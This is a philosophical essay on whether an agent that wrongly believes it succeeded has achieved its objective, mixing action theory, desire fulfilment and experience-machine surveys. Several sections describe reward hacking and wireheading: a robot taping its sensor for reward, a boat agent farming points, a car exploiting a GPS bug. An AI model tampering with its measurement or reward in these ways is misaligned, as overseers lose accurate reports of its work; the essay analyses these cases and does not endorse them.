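# Whether an Agent That Misperceives Its Own Effects Has Achieved Its Objective

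## Four ways an outcome and a belief about it can combine

An operator tells a robot to close a valve. The robot turns the handle and stops when a sensor on the pipe reads "closed". The sensor sometimes reads "closed" when the valve is open, so the robot may stop while water is still running. People, animals and computer programs can also wrongly believe that their actions have brought about what they wanted. Whether such an agent has achieved its objective is a question for the philosophy of desire and well-being, and for the part of computer science that studies machines that learn from feedback.

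The valve is either closed or open, and the robot believes one or the other, which gives four cases.

| | Valve closed | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot believes it closed** | Success, and the robot believes so | False success |
| **Robot believes it open** | Unrecognised success | Failure, and the robot believes so |

"False success" can also describe an agent's report, as when a robot says a valve is closed while believing it is open, but the table covers only beliefs. Its labels also assume that the objective is for the valve to be closed. Someone who thinks the robot's objective was only to get a "closed" reading would label the top right cell a success, and this view is harder to dismiss than it seems.

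The two mismatched cases have different practical effects. After an unrecognised success, the robot keeps turning the handle, which wastes effort and may damage the thread, but it is still checking, whereas after a false success it stops checking. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, shows how serious the consequences of a false success can be. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. Instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. They turned off the coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

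### The basic terms, applied to the robot

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed, and its environment is whatever it acts on. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes their interaction in numbered steps. At step t the agent sends the environment an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. For the robot, an action is a turn of the handle and an observation is the sensor's report. The history is the record so far, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), for example turn, "open", turn, "closed". The world state is the state of everything outside the agent, including whether the valve is closed. The robot can learn about it only through its observations.

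A belief, in this setting, is a probability for each possible state. Suppose that a turn of the handle closes the valve nine times in ten. Suppose also that the sensor always reports "closed" for a closed valve, but gives the same report for one open valve in five. Before it reads the sensor, the robot gives a closed valve a probability of 0.9. If the sensor then reports "closed", Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives:

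P(valve closed, given the report) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

About one such report in 46 comes from an open valve, so even a robot that reasons correctly will occasionally end up in false success. The two rows of the table simplify this. The robot counts as believing the valve is closed when it considers that probable enough to stop work.

Reward is a number that an agent receives at each step, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose actions that bring more of it. A designer might wire the robot to receive 1 whenever the sensor reads "closed" and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* treats reward as one part of the agent's observation. Like the rest of the observation, reward arrives through a channel that can fail.

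A utility function scores outcomes. The outcomes may be histories, as in Hibbard's framework, or states of the environment, as for the "utility agents" in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For example, a utility function could give 1 to a closed valve and 0 to an open one. A robot that uses this function and assigns a probability of 0.98 to the valve being closed expects a utility of 0.98 if it stops now. Its reward can differ from its utility. If the valve is open but the sensor reports "closed", the robot receives a reward of 1 in a state whose utility is 0.

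All of these definitions cleanly separate the agent from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this separation with a man playing a video game, who observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. A physical robot is not separated from its environment in this way. Its sensor sits on the same pipe as the valve, where rust, water and the robot's own arm can reach it.

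### Three faults that can occur separately

The robot may stop work beside an open valve because an input is corrupted, meaning that an observation or reward no longer reflects what its designer intended it to measure. It may also stop because it has a false belief about the state of the world, or because the objective its designer wrote down does not match the designer's purpose. Writers often confuse these three problems, which often occur together, but any one of them can occur alone.

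A robot can corrupt its own sensor input without forming a false belief. Suppose the sensor works by light and reports "closed" when its window goes dark. The robot has to paint the pipe, so it tapes over the window, and the sensor then reports "closed" whether the valve is open or closed. The robot can allow for this because the taping is part of its history. The report is now equally likely from an open valve and a closed one, so Bayes' rule returns whatever probability the robot started with. If it gave a closed valve a probability of 0.1 before reading the sensor, it gives 0.1 afterwards. If its objective is a closed valve, it ignores the sensor and feels for the end of the handle's travel.

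If the same robot is rewarded for "closed" readings, it has a reason to tape the window and leave the valve alone. The objective is then wrong as well as the input, but the robot still believes nothing false. Ring and Orseau similarly point out that a reinforcement-learning agent that overwrites its own reward keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees in a goal area fakes some, as if by taping pictures to its camera lens. They also point out that a camera with a picture in front of it still shows exactly what is in front of it. The taped sensor likewise still detects darkness correctly. An input is therefore corrupt only in relation to the features of the world that matter for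 the task.

An agent can hold a false belief even when its input is sound and its objective is the right one. If the robot's sensor instead reports the position of the handle, it may accurately report that the handle lies across the pipe. On most valves that means closed, but a fitter put this handle on the wrong way round, so here it means open, and the robot's model of the valve is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and risks shooting themselves in the head while trying to dry their hair. That person may have excellent eyesight and a reasonable objective, but is wrong about what the object is.

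An objective can fail to match the designer's purpose even when the sensor and the robot's belief are both correct. The designer wants to keep a tank from overflowing and writes down "valve closed" as the objective. The robot closes the valve, the sensor reports it correctly, and the robot believes it, but the tank overflows because a second pipe feeds it. The same mismatch appears in a well-known machine learning case from 2016. Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for a high score while losing every race.

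Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, retell the boat story and put it under one heading, "reward corruption", with two others: a house robot that finds its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. Their formalism has a true reward, which the designer's objective assigns to the actual state s, and an observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

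observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

The boat in the lagoon and the robot in the shower both have a low true reward and a high observed reward. Grouping them together is sensible for measuring how much the designer loses, because the loss is the same whatever caused it, but too coarse for determining what the agent has achieved. The boat does hit the targets that earn it points, while the number the robot receives in the shower doesn't measure anything.

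More recent work distinguishes the cases. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a badly specified reward, and "wireheading" for the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. They separate the two because a badly specified reward needs a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, makes a similar distinction in a simulated task where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and earns extra reward for relieving built-in "needs". An agent that drops the key and picks it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need, is "farming". An agent that uses a special action to reset its needs directly is wireheading. With the reset action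 available, a standard learning algorithm solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Neither exploit requires the agent to believe anything false.

Writers still don't all use "wireheading" in the same way. In a 2019 paper, Everitt, Hutter and their colleagues note that some writers apply the term to tampering with the program that computes the reward, and they treat tampering with that program's input as a separate problem. The broad sense is more convenient here, so "wireheading" will mean gaining reward by interfering with how it is measured or delivered, instead of by doing the task.

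The relief valve at Three Mile Island fits none of the pure cases. It had stuck open once before, about a year before the accident, and the plant then added an indicator light in the control room. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The light worked as built, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

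### Delusions that agents cause and delusions that happen to them

"Delusion" can be confusing here because the technical literature uses it for a corrupted signal rather than a false belief. Everitt and Hutter define a "self-delusion function" that takes the reward an evaluator gives and returns the reward the agent receives. If a chess-playing agent rigs its sensor to report a win every time, the function returns 1 for every game, including those the agent lost. They call this self-delusion even though the agent may correctly predict that the rigged sensor will report 1. Most people would call that cheating, and would call the agent deluded only if it thought it had won the games it lost.

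A robot that tapes its own sensor causes the corruption itself. Corruption can also happen to the robot, as when its sensor rusts until it always reports "closed". This second kind is more likely to produce a false belief, because the robot's history may contain no record of the change. With the figures used earlier, a robot unaware of the rust still assumes that the sensor reports one open valve in five as closed. When it gets a "closed" report, it raises its probability that the valve is closed from 0.9 to 0.98, although the report is now uninformative and the correct probability is still 0.9. Self-inflicted corruption can also deceive the robot, but only if the robot tapes the sensor and then erases its record of having done so.

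Everitt and Hutter assume that unless the agent deliberately tampers, the reward it receives is the reward the evaluator gave. This is reasonable for a study of incentives, but it excludes accidents such as the rusted sensor. Some cases are partly accidental and partly deliberate. The house robot presumably gets its first high reward by accident, when it discovers the short circuit, but if it returns to the shower for more, it does so by choice. In the 2019 paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car did not create the bug but decided to rely on it.

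### Where the question comes from

A designer can define the robot's objective in three ways. An observation-based objective scores the robot only on its observations, so a "closed" report is enough, whether or not the robot has applied tape. A model-based objective scores it on the world state that its learned model infers from the history, so tape it remembers applying does not raise its score, but rust it has not noticed may. A world-based objective scores it on whether the valve is actually closed, which the robot may be unable to compute.

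Researchers on learning agents arrived at these distinctions by studying agents that control their own inputs. The word "wireheading" goes back to *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), in which rats pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the brain's reward centre. That work began when Olds noticed a rat returning to the spot where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of James Olds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) makes clear that the starving rats usually featured in the story, which chose stimulation over food, came from later experiments. Ring and Orseau formalized wireheading with their "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

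Philosophers of well-being, who study what makes a life go well for the person living it, came to the subject by asking whether a pleasure does a person less good when it rests on a mistake, and whether a fulfilled desire benefits someone who never learns of it. Everitt and Hutter connect the two literatures in a footnote about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device for supplying pleasant delusions. They write that an agent built to maximise reward would enter the machine, while one built to maximise utility over states of the world would not. This prediction concerns what each agent would choose and leaves open whether the agent that enters has achieved its objective.

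## What it means to fulfil a desire, carry out an intention and achieve a goal

An objective can be a desire that something be the case or an intention to bring it about, and the two have different conditions of success. Philosophers worked out these conditions for people. This section assumes, for comparison, that the robot can have desires and intentions too.

### Fulfilment and contentment

On what philosophers call the standard view, a desire is a relation between someone and a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Someone who wants the valve closed stands in this relation to the proposition that the valve is closed. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, gives the condition of success for a person S and a proposition p:

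S's desire that p is satisfied if and only if p is true; otherwise it is frustrated.

"Satisfied" is the usual word in this literature, but it also describes a feeling, so "fulfilled" is clearer. The condition does not include what S believes. The robot's desire that the valve be closed is unfulfilled if the valve is open, however confident the robot is that it is closed. If the valve is closed, the desire is fulfilled, even if the robot thinks the valve is open and keeps turning the handle.

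Contentment is the feeling, or the end of striving, that usually follows the belief that a desire is fulfilled. A false belief can produce it as easily as a true one. Someone who wrongly thinks the stove is off feels as relieved as someone who is right, and the robot with a misleading sensor stops turning the valve just as it would if the valve were closed.

Shaw distinguishes three meanings of "Tom's desire is satisfied". The first is that the proposition Tom desires is true. The second is that Tom's state of mind has a true content, as a true belief does. These two usually go together. The third is that the desire has "terminated normally", as hunger does when someone eats. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, which makes the content of the desire true but does not end the desire. A pill that erases appetite ends the desire to eat without satisfying it. By "normal" Shaw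 means the way an appetite is supposed to end, given its biological function, regardless of how often it ends that way.

Contentment based on a false belief is more like the effect of the pill. When the sensor wrongly reports "closed", the robot stops trying to close the valve, but not because the valve has closed. This would not be a normal ending even if the sensor were wrong nine times in ten. Shaw finds it plausible that whenever a desire terminates normally, its content is true. If so, a false belief that the valve is closed cannot satisfy the desire for a closed valve in any of the three senses.

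Something can end a desire without being what the desire was for. Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's reply to an idea in Bertrand Russell's work, that a desire is for whatever ends it. If that were so, a man who wanted an apple but lost his appetite because he was punched in the stomach would have wanted the punch all along. So the fact that the "closed" reading makes the robot stop doesn't show that it wanted only the reading, though this doesn't prove that it wanted a closed valve.

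A desire can also disappear before it is fulfilled. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. On the standard view, his earlier desire seems to be satisfied, since he did eat. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (2008) think this is plainly wrong. They would call the desire "cancelled", a third status besides satisfied and frustrated. Their examples are desires that Derek Parfit called conditional on their own persistence, such as a passing wish to go swimming by moonlight, which gives nobody a reason to swim once it has passed. Other desires still give people reasons after they end. If Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it, even though Alice no longer wants anything.

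Shaw does not accept the standard view in general but thinks it can handle Tom's case without a third status. The proposition that Tom eats is true, but his desire cannot terminate normally after it has ended, just as a song cannot end after it is over. So "Tom's desire was satisfied" is true in one sense and false in another.

The same distinction applies to false success, because an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded usually stops wanting the outcome. Suppose the robot stops at noon, wrongly believing that the valve is closed, and a technician closes it five minutes later. The valve is now closed, as the robot wanted (unless it wanted this done by noon), but its false belief had already ended that desire. An operator who wants the water off, whatever the robot is doing, gets what they want at 12:05.

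### Direction of fit

The robot can both believe that the valve is closed and want it to be closed. The belief and the desire have the same content, but they differ in what needs correcting when the valve is open. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man buys margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the man's list is fine and he has bought the wrong thing.

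The philosopher John Searle made "direction of fit" the standard name for a difference between beliefs and desires or intentions. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire or an intention. Searle places the "responsibility" for a mismatch on the believer in the first case and on the world in the second. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, objects that this is only a metaphor. If someone believes it will rain tomorrow and the day is dry, the world has failed to match the belief just as it would have failed to match a wish for rain. Searle's answer is that people can correct the belief by changing their minds, but can't put things right by calling the desire mistaken. Kissine accepts this as a description of how rational people behave but not as an explanation of the difference.

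In a false success, the robot wants the valve closed and believes that it is, but the valve is still open. The robot's belief is therefore false and its desire is unfulfilled. Learning the truth corrects the belief and gives the robot a reason to return to the handle, but only closing the valve fulfils the desire. Taping over the sensor neither corrects the belief nor fulfils the desire.

### What an intention adds

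A desire is fulfilled when the desired event happens, whatever causes it. In an example that Kissine takes from Searle's account, the desire for a glass of water is fulfilled as soon as the person gets one. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, gives the example of wanting one's house painted, a desire that any painter can fulfil by any method. Carrying out an intention also depends on how the event comes about. If I intend to lift my arm and somebody else lifts it with a rope and pulley, I have not carried out my intention. People can also intend only what they think they can bring about. As Zaibert points out, someone can want it to rain tomorrow but can't intend it.

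Searle explains this by including a causal condition in the content of the intention. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle's later book *Rationality in Action*, writes out the content of an intention to raise one's arm roughly as follows:

I raise my arm, and this intention causes me to raise my arm.

Searle calls an intention formed before the act a "prior intention". He adds an "intention in action", which accompanies the movement and is close to what people ordinarily call trying. McDowell (2011) illustrates the two with a pedestrian on a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. When it does, her prior intention starts to produce intentions in action, which are intentions to move her legs. On Searle's account, each intention must cause what it is an intention to do.

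In another case, the robot has two wheels, only one of which works the valve. It turns the wrong wheel, and a timer happens to close the valve at the same time. The sensor correctly reports "closed", and the robot stops. Its desire that the valve be closed is fulfilled, and its belief that the valve is closed is true. But it has not carried out its intention to close the valve, and if it believes that it closed the valve, it is wrong. This case belongs in the top left cell of the original table, "Success, and the robot believes so", although it is a false success with respect to the robot's own action. The mistake will matter the next time, when the timer is off and the robot turns the wrong wheel again.

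"Achieve" is closer to "carry out" than to "fulfil". Someone who wanted rain and got it has a fulfilled desire, but hardly anyone would say that they had achieved rain. If the robot's objective is to close the valve, it has not achieved that objective when the timer closes the valve. But if the designer specified only that the valve be closed, the timer fulfilled the objective, and a designer who checks only the valve's final state will count the robot as fully successful.

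### Success by accident

An intention may cause the intended result, but not in the right way. Suppose the robot strains so hard at the wrong wheel that it trips a circuit breaker. The valve is built to shut when the power fails, so it closes. The robot's intention caused the valve to close, but the robot did not close it intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The best-known examples come from Donald Davidson, who held that a person's beliefs and desires cause their intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes two of them. In one, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens without his choosing it. In the other, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy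 to death. The climber does not act at all, while the gunman does act by firing, but the death does not come about in the way he intended.

One proposed solution requires the result to follow the agent's plan, at least roughly. This excludes the pigs and the circuit breaker. Others require the agent to guide the movement as it happens, or the movement to respond to changing conditions. The climber's grip would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been sticky, so it fails the second of these tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed solution. Zaibert describes a case in which following the plan does not seem to be enough. Robert calculates that his plane will pass over Chicago 90 minutes after take-off, and he drops a heavy stone from it to kill Lisa, who lives there. The stone hits her exactly as he planned, but Zaibert doubts that Robert killed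 her intentionally.

### Whether achieving something requires knowing it

On Searle's account, an agent can carry out an intention without knowing that it has succeeded. Anscombe, however, held that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that they are doing it. If you ask a man why he is pumping water and he replies that he wasn't aware he was, he was not pumping it intentionally.

She also thought that people have this knowledge without observing themselves. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) discusses two of her examples. In one, the director of a building project cannot see the site and receives no reports, but knows what the house is like because he gives the orders that produce it. In the other, Anscombe writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut and can still say what she is writing. She calls this practical knowledge and, borrowing a phrase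 from Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge derives from the facts it is about.

Anscombe writes that if the chalk had left no mark, "my knowledge would have been the same". Some commentators take her to mean it, which might seem to help a deluded agent. Özaltun argues that Anscombe is voicing an objection she goes on to ridicule, since nobody can know what they have written if they have written nothing. Özaltun's reading fits better with another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Anscombe calls this a mistake of performance, not of judgment, because the fault lies in what the person did. But what the person said is still false. Similarly, the robot at the wrong wheel may think "I am closing the valve", but it cannot know this because it is not closing the valve.

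Anscombe's view therefore does not support counting a false success as a real one. But it raises a doubt about unrecognised success, because an agent that does not know it is closing the valve would not be closing it intentionally.

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson rejected the requirement that a person must know or confidently believe he is doing something in order to do it intentionally. He described a man who presses hard on a stack of paper, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, without knowing or confidently believing that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the man is in fact making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

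Anscombe's defenders reply that someone can know what they are doing before they have finished doing it. If only five copies come out, the man can usually make five more, so he can know all along that he is making ten. This reply doesn't cover the case in which he has only one try. Michael Thompson, one of these defenders, compares that case to buying a lottery ticket, where success would be too lucky to be intentional.

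Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give a stronger case than the carbon copies, because years of practice explain the agent's success better than luck does. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, against a league average of .263. When he swings with great control and gets a hit, he gets it intentionally. But he fails about two times in three, so he usually does not know, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates a much higher rate of failure than knowledge does.

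Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, defends Anscombe by examining the kind of action in Davidson's example, making ten copies. Stathopoulos classes this as an achievement, like winning a race, which someone is doing only if they will go on to have won. Perhaps nobody does these things intentionally, and the man in Davidson's example only intentionally does something that may result in ten copies, such as pressing hard. Or perhaps anyone who is intentionally making ten copies does know that they will succeed. The first option protects Anscombe's thesis but has a serious drawback, since it also means that nobody wins a race intentionally.

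Davidson himself kept a weaker requirement, that the agent must know what they are doing under at least one description. The copier, for example, knows that he is writing. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, thinks that weakening the requirement in this way concedes too much, and raises a further problem for Anscombe. A swimmer in the middle of the Channel cannot know that she is swimming across it if there is not yet a fact about whether she will arrive. Kneer proposes assessing the claim from a later time. Once she has arrived, it may be correct to say that she knew she was swimming across.

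These arguments all concern what an agent knows while acting. Whether it must know afterwards that it has succeeded is a separate question, and another of Davidson's examples, which Stathopoulos quotes, suggests that it need not. A man writes a will to provide for his children and remains unsure until his death whether it will succeed. If the will does provide for them, he has done what he set out to do without ever knowing it.

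### The four cases again

The table applies these conditions to the four combinations of valve state and belief. The last column adds a different desire, to believe that the valve is closed.

| Case | Desire that the valve be closed | Intention to close the valve | Desire to believe that the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valve closed, robot believes it closed** | Fulfilled | Carried out, if the robot closed it in the right way | Fulfilled |
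| **Valve open, robot believes it closed (false success)** | Unfulfilled | Not carried out | Fulfilled |
| **Valve closed, robot believes it open (unrecognised success)** | Fulfilled | Carried out, if the robot closed it in the right way | Unfulfilled |
| **Valve open, robot believes it open** | Unfulfilled | Not carried out | Unfulfilled |

Someone who accepts Anscombe's requirement can also accept the third row, as long as the robot knew what it was doing while it turned the handle and changed its mind only when a faulty sensor reported "open".

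In the second row, the false belief fulfils only the desire to have that belief. This is consistent with the standard view, because the robot wanted it to be true that it believes the valve is closed, and it does believe this. A false belief alone can fulfil a desire about the robot's own beliefs or experiences, but never a desire about the valve.

People have desires of both kinds, often at once. A traveller on a train wants her stove to be off and also wants to stop worrying about it. If the stove is on but a friend tells her that he has checked and it is off, she stops worrying, so he has fulfilled her second desire but not her first. If she also wants to know that the stove is off, that desire is unfulfilled too, because nobody can know something that is false.

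Even a true belief may fall short of knowledge. The robot with the rusted sensor may close the valve and, relying on a "closed" report, correctly believe that it has done so. Many philosophers would deny that the robot knows this, because the report is uninformative.

A desire for a "closed" reading is different again, because the reading can appear without the robot believing that the valve is closed, for example when the robot has taped over its own sensor. A robot that wants the valve closed and one that wants only the reading may turn the same handle and stop at the same moment. If the sensor reads "closed" while the valve is still open, only the robot that wanted the reading has what it wanted. Whether a robot got what it wanted therefore depends on what gives it one of these desires rather than the other.

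## Whether pleasure that rests on a false belief is worth less

A false success leaves a desire unfulfilled, but it can feel as good as a real one. If feeling good is all that ultimately makes a life go well, an agent who never discovers the mistake may lose nothing. Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question about hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad for them in itself.

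Hedonism in this sense is a theory of well-being, not of motivation or morality. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) points out that pleasure at someone else's misfortune may make a person's life go better for them even though it is morally repugnant. People can also want things besides pleasure, and a hedonist about well-being denies only that getting those things benefits them apart from the pleasure involved.

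Hedonism is one of several mental-state theories, which imply that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of winning a Nobel Prize, which on these theories improves the winner's life only through its effects on their mind, such as pleasure. Another mental-state theory holds that people benefit from believing they are getting what they want, not from actually getting it. On that theory, an undetected false success is worth as much as a real one.

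Older objections to hedonism mostly concerned which mental states are valuable. Sigmund Freud refused painkillers during his last illness because they dulled his thinking, which suggests that clear thought can be worth more than comfort. But clear thought is a mental state too. A case against every theory that values only mental states has to keep a person's experiences the same and change only the facts.

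### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

The best-known attempt is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two years. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening.

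Nozick asks whether the reader would plug into the experience machine for life, and he rules out irrelevant reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so the reader need not stay outside to help them. He also asks the reader to ignore who would service the machines and any brief distress before plugging in.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised his experience machine thought experiment. Friendly beings from another galaxy now provide the machines, and the user can program the rest of her life at once and will not remember doing so. He also asked more precisely whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. Preferring the machine to torture does not answer that question, because it shows only that the machine is better than something very bad.

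Nozick thinks people would refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make. He also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. Such a machine would work like the timer that closed the valve while the robot was turning the wrong wheel. The valve would really be closed, but Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them.

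Nozick also describes an artist who is deceived without a machine. His critics and friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him while seeming to love him. In a similar case from Shelly Kagan, a businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him and that his colleagues and community respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. Kagan compares him with a businessman whose life feels exactly the same and whose beliefs about it are true. Hedonism implies that the two men's lives were equally good for them, which many people find hard to believe.

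### From what people prefer to what is good for them

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces Nozick's argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for them.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Bramble thinks that Nozick offered no argument for the claim that plugging in would not be best, and expected readers to find it obvious once they imagined the choice. Other philosophers have tried to support it with people's preferences. The simplest way to do this is as a deduction:

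1. The vast majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure.
2. Therefore, reality is good for people in itself.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

This version is invalid because people can value something that is not good for them in itself. Most people want to be rich, for instance, but a person can live well without wealth. Silverstein thinks the word "matters" obscures this distinction. "Reality matters to us" can mean that we care about reality or that it makes our lives go better, and the argument shifts from the first meaning to the second.

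A defender could add the premise that whatever nearly everyone wants for its own sake is good for them. That would exclude wealth, which people mostly want for what it buys. Silverstein replies by imagining a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Smoking gives them no enjoyment, and they neglect everything else for it. It is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

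Nozick himself did not derive value from desire. He wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that this is why they desire it. This suggests a better way to use people's preferences, as evidence that calls for an explanation. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) state the first two of the following premises, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the step from there to value:

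1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality to life in an experience machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself.
4. Therefore, hedonism is probably false.

A few exceptions, such as the cigarettes, need not undermine an inference to the best explanation, since it does not assume that people always desire what is good for them. But the inference works only if people do prefer reality and the proposed explanations of that preference are better than their rivals. Surveys can test whether people have this preference and give some indication of why. It is harder to test whether the preference is a sign of what is good for them.

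### What people say they would choose

Dan Weijers (2014, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*) gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and explained it. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who refused the machine rejected one of the scenario's stipulations, which philosophers call "imaginative resistance". For example, they worried that the machine would break down or fail to provide the promised bliss. If we leave out these students, about 22 in all, 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still refused. Imaginative resistance alone therefore doesn't explain why a majority refused, although the reasons people write down may not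 be their real ones.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine and found that a smaller majority, 71%, would refuse it. When they replaced the machine with an "experience pill", the share of people willing to accept rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it need not be wrong about their friends or their work. We would expect this increase if people dislike the machine largely because it deceives them. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank and electrodes, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

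People may object to artificial pleasure even when it involves no deception. A 2021 study by K. Inglis at a Chinese university described a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high and no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants thought we should want a future in which every sentient being is plugged in. Their answers may reflect moral views about the world's future as well as views about what is good for each individual.

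### Status quo bias

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people who refuse the experience machine are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real. He asked undergraduates whether they would want to be unplugged if they learned that they had been in such a machine all along. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to be unplugged when they were told nothing about their real life. That share fell to 13% when they were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% when they were told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

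Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. It could make people outside the machine refuse to enter and people inside it refuse to leave, whatever they thought about the value of reality. De Brigard (2025) also suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion may influence these choices.

De Brigard's experiment was small and did not exactly reverse Nozick's. Each version had only 24 participants, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. Leaving the machine would also mean losing the relationships they had known, which Basil Smith (2011) thought could exaggerate the appearance of status quo bias. Hawkins (2016) raises a more basic problem in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. The machine in De Brigard's story had produced an ordinary life, with good and bad parts, whereas Nozick's supplies the best experiences possible.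 Reluctance to leave an ordinary simulated life suggests that such a life is not terrible, but Nozick needs to show only that life on a perfect machine would not be the best life.

Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking people what would be best for a stranger. The stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He must now pick one or the other for the rest of his life. About 55% of respondents said the machine would be best for him. Weijers considered this scenario relatively free of bias and concluded that it gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

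The scenario also made life in the machine far more pleasant than real life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can think reality is good in itself and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 respondents chose reality for Boris. The questionnaire didn't offer "it makes no difference", the answer a hedonist should give, as an option. But respondents also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

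Weijers and Nicholls, in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, object that reality is a "freebie" in comparisons of this kind. If two lives are equally pleasant, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality is good in itself should choose the real one, since they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result therefore suggests that few people are certain that reality is worthless in itself, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

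People may value reality partly for the company of particular people. In a survey presented in *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), 42% of 140 people said that accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them. Another 101 people read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines, and 68% of them would accept. A critic of hedonism can explain the higher figure by saying that reality had lost something valuable, contact with loved ones, while a hedonist can say that life outside would now be lonely and so less pleasant.

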